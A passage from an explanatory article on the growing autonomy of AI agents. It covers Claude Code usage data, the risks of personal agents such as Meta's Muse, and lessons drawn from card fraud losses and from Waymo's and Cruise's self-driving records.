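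The longest turns also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that people were giving existing models more freedom and not just responding to better ones. Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It has a commercial interest in this claim, but data on its own staff offer some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

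Delegation kept growing after that. Anthropic reported that, in June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's command-line users had at some point turned off approvals or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. The share who had written a rule to skip some approvals was rising by about one percentage point a week. According to a separate Anthropic report with data up to April, Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

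People who use personal agents will probably follow the first half of this pattern and approve more without looking, but they are less likely to follow the second half. A programmer often watches the agent work and can interrupt it mid-turn, while Muse keeps going after the user has closed the app. Programmers can also judge code by running it. Nobody can test an email to a landlord before sending it, and by the time the user interrupts, the landlord may have read it.

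### Card fraud and self-driving cars

The payment card industry has dealt with fraud for decades, and its losses show that total harm can rise while the error rate falls. The Nilson Report, a payments newsletter, put worldwide losses from card fraud at $22.8 billion in 2016 and $33.8 billion in 2023. Losses per $100 of spending fell from just over 7 cents to about 6.5 cents, but spending rose by more than 60%, so total losses rose by almost half.

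Fraud also moved to online shopping, where thieves need only a card's details, after chips made cards much harder to copy. Card companies never eliminated fraud, but they kept it low enough that people keep using cards without much thought. Personal agents could end up similarly, with a steady level of loss that most users accept.

The comparison with card fraud works best for prompt injection, because both involve an attacker, and much less well for an agent that misreads its own user. Card fraud is also easier to recognize, because the cardholder didn't make the purchase. When an agent orders the wrong shirt, the shop, the user and the agent company can disagree about whether anything went wrong. Nobody adds up the losses from agents' mistakes, which fall mostly on users, whereas banks and shops bear most of the losses from card fraud, so they count them carefully and spend money on preventing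 them.

Self-driving cars are a more hopeful precedent, though progress was slow and people had good reason to doubt it for years. Google started its project in 2009, and Waymo, which grew out of it, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In 2025, Waymo's researchers reported that in 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers have on comparable roads.

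Waymo succeeded by limiting where its cars could go. It began in a few areas it had mapped in detail and added others gradually, so its cars drove more miles only as the company gained confidence in them. Meta gave Muse to millions of people within weeks and let them connect it to almost anything. A passenger also tells a car exactly where to go, and nearly everyone agrees on what counts as a crash, but there is no similar agreement about what an agent should have understood from "tidy up my inbox".

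Mistakes also hurt the companies that made them. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a rival owned mainly by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. This fits Zuckerberg's claim that companies suffer when their products are unsafe, but in this case that required a visible injury and a regulator with the power to take the cars off the road.
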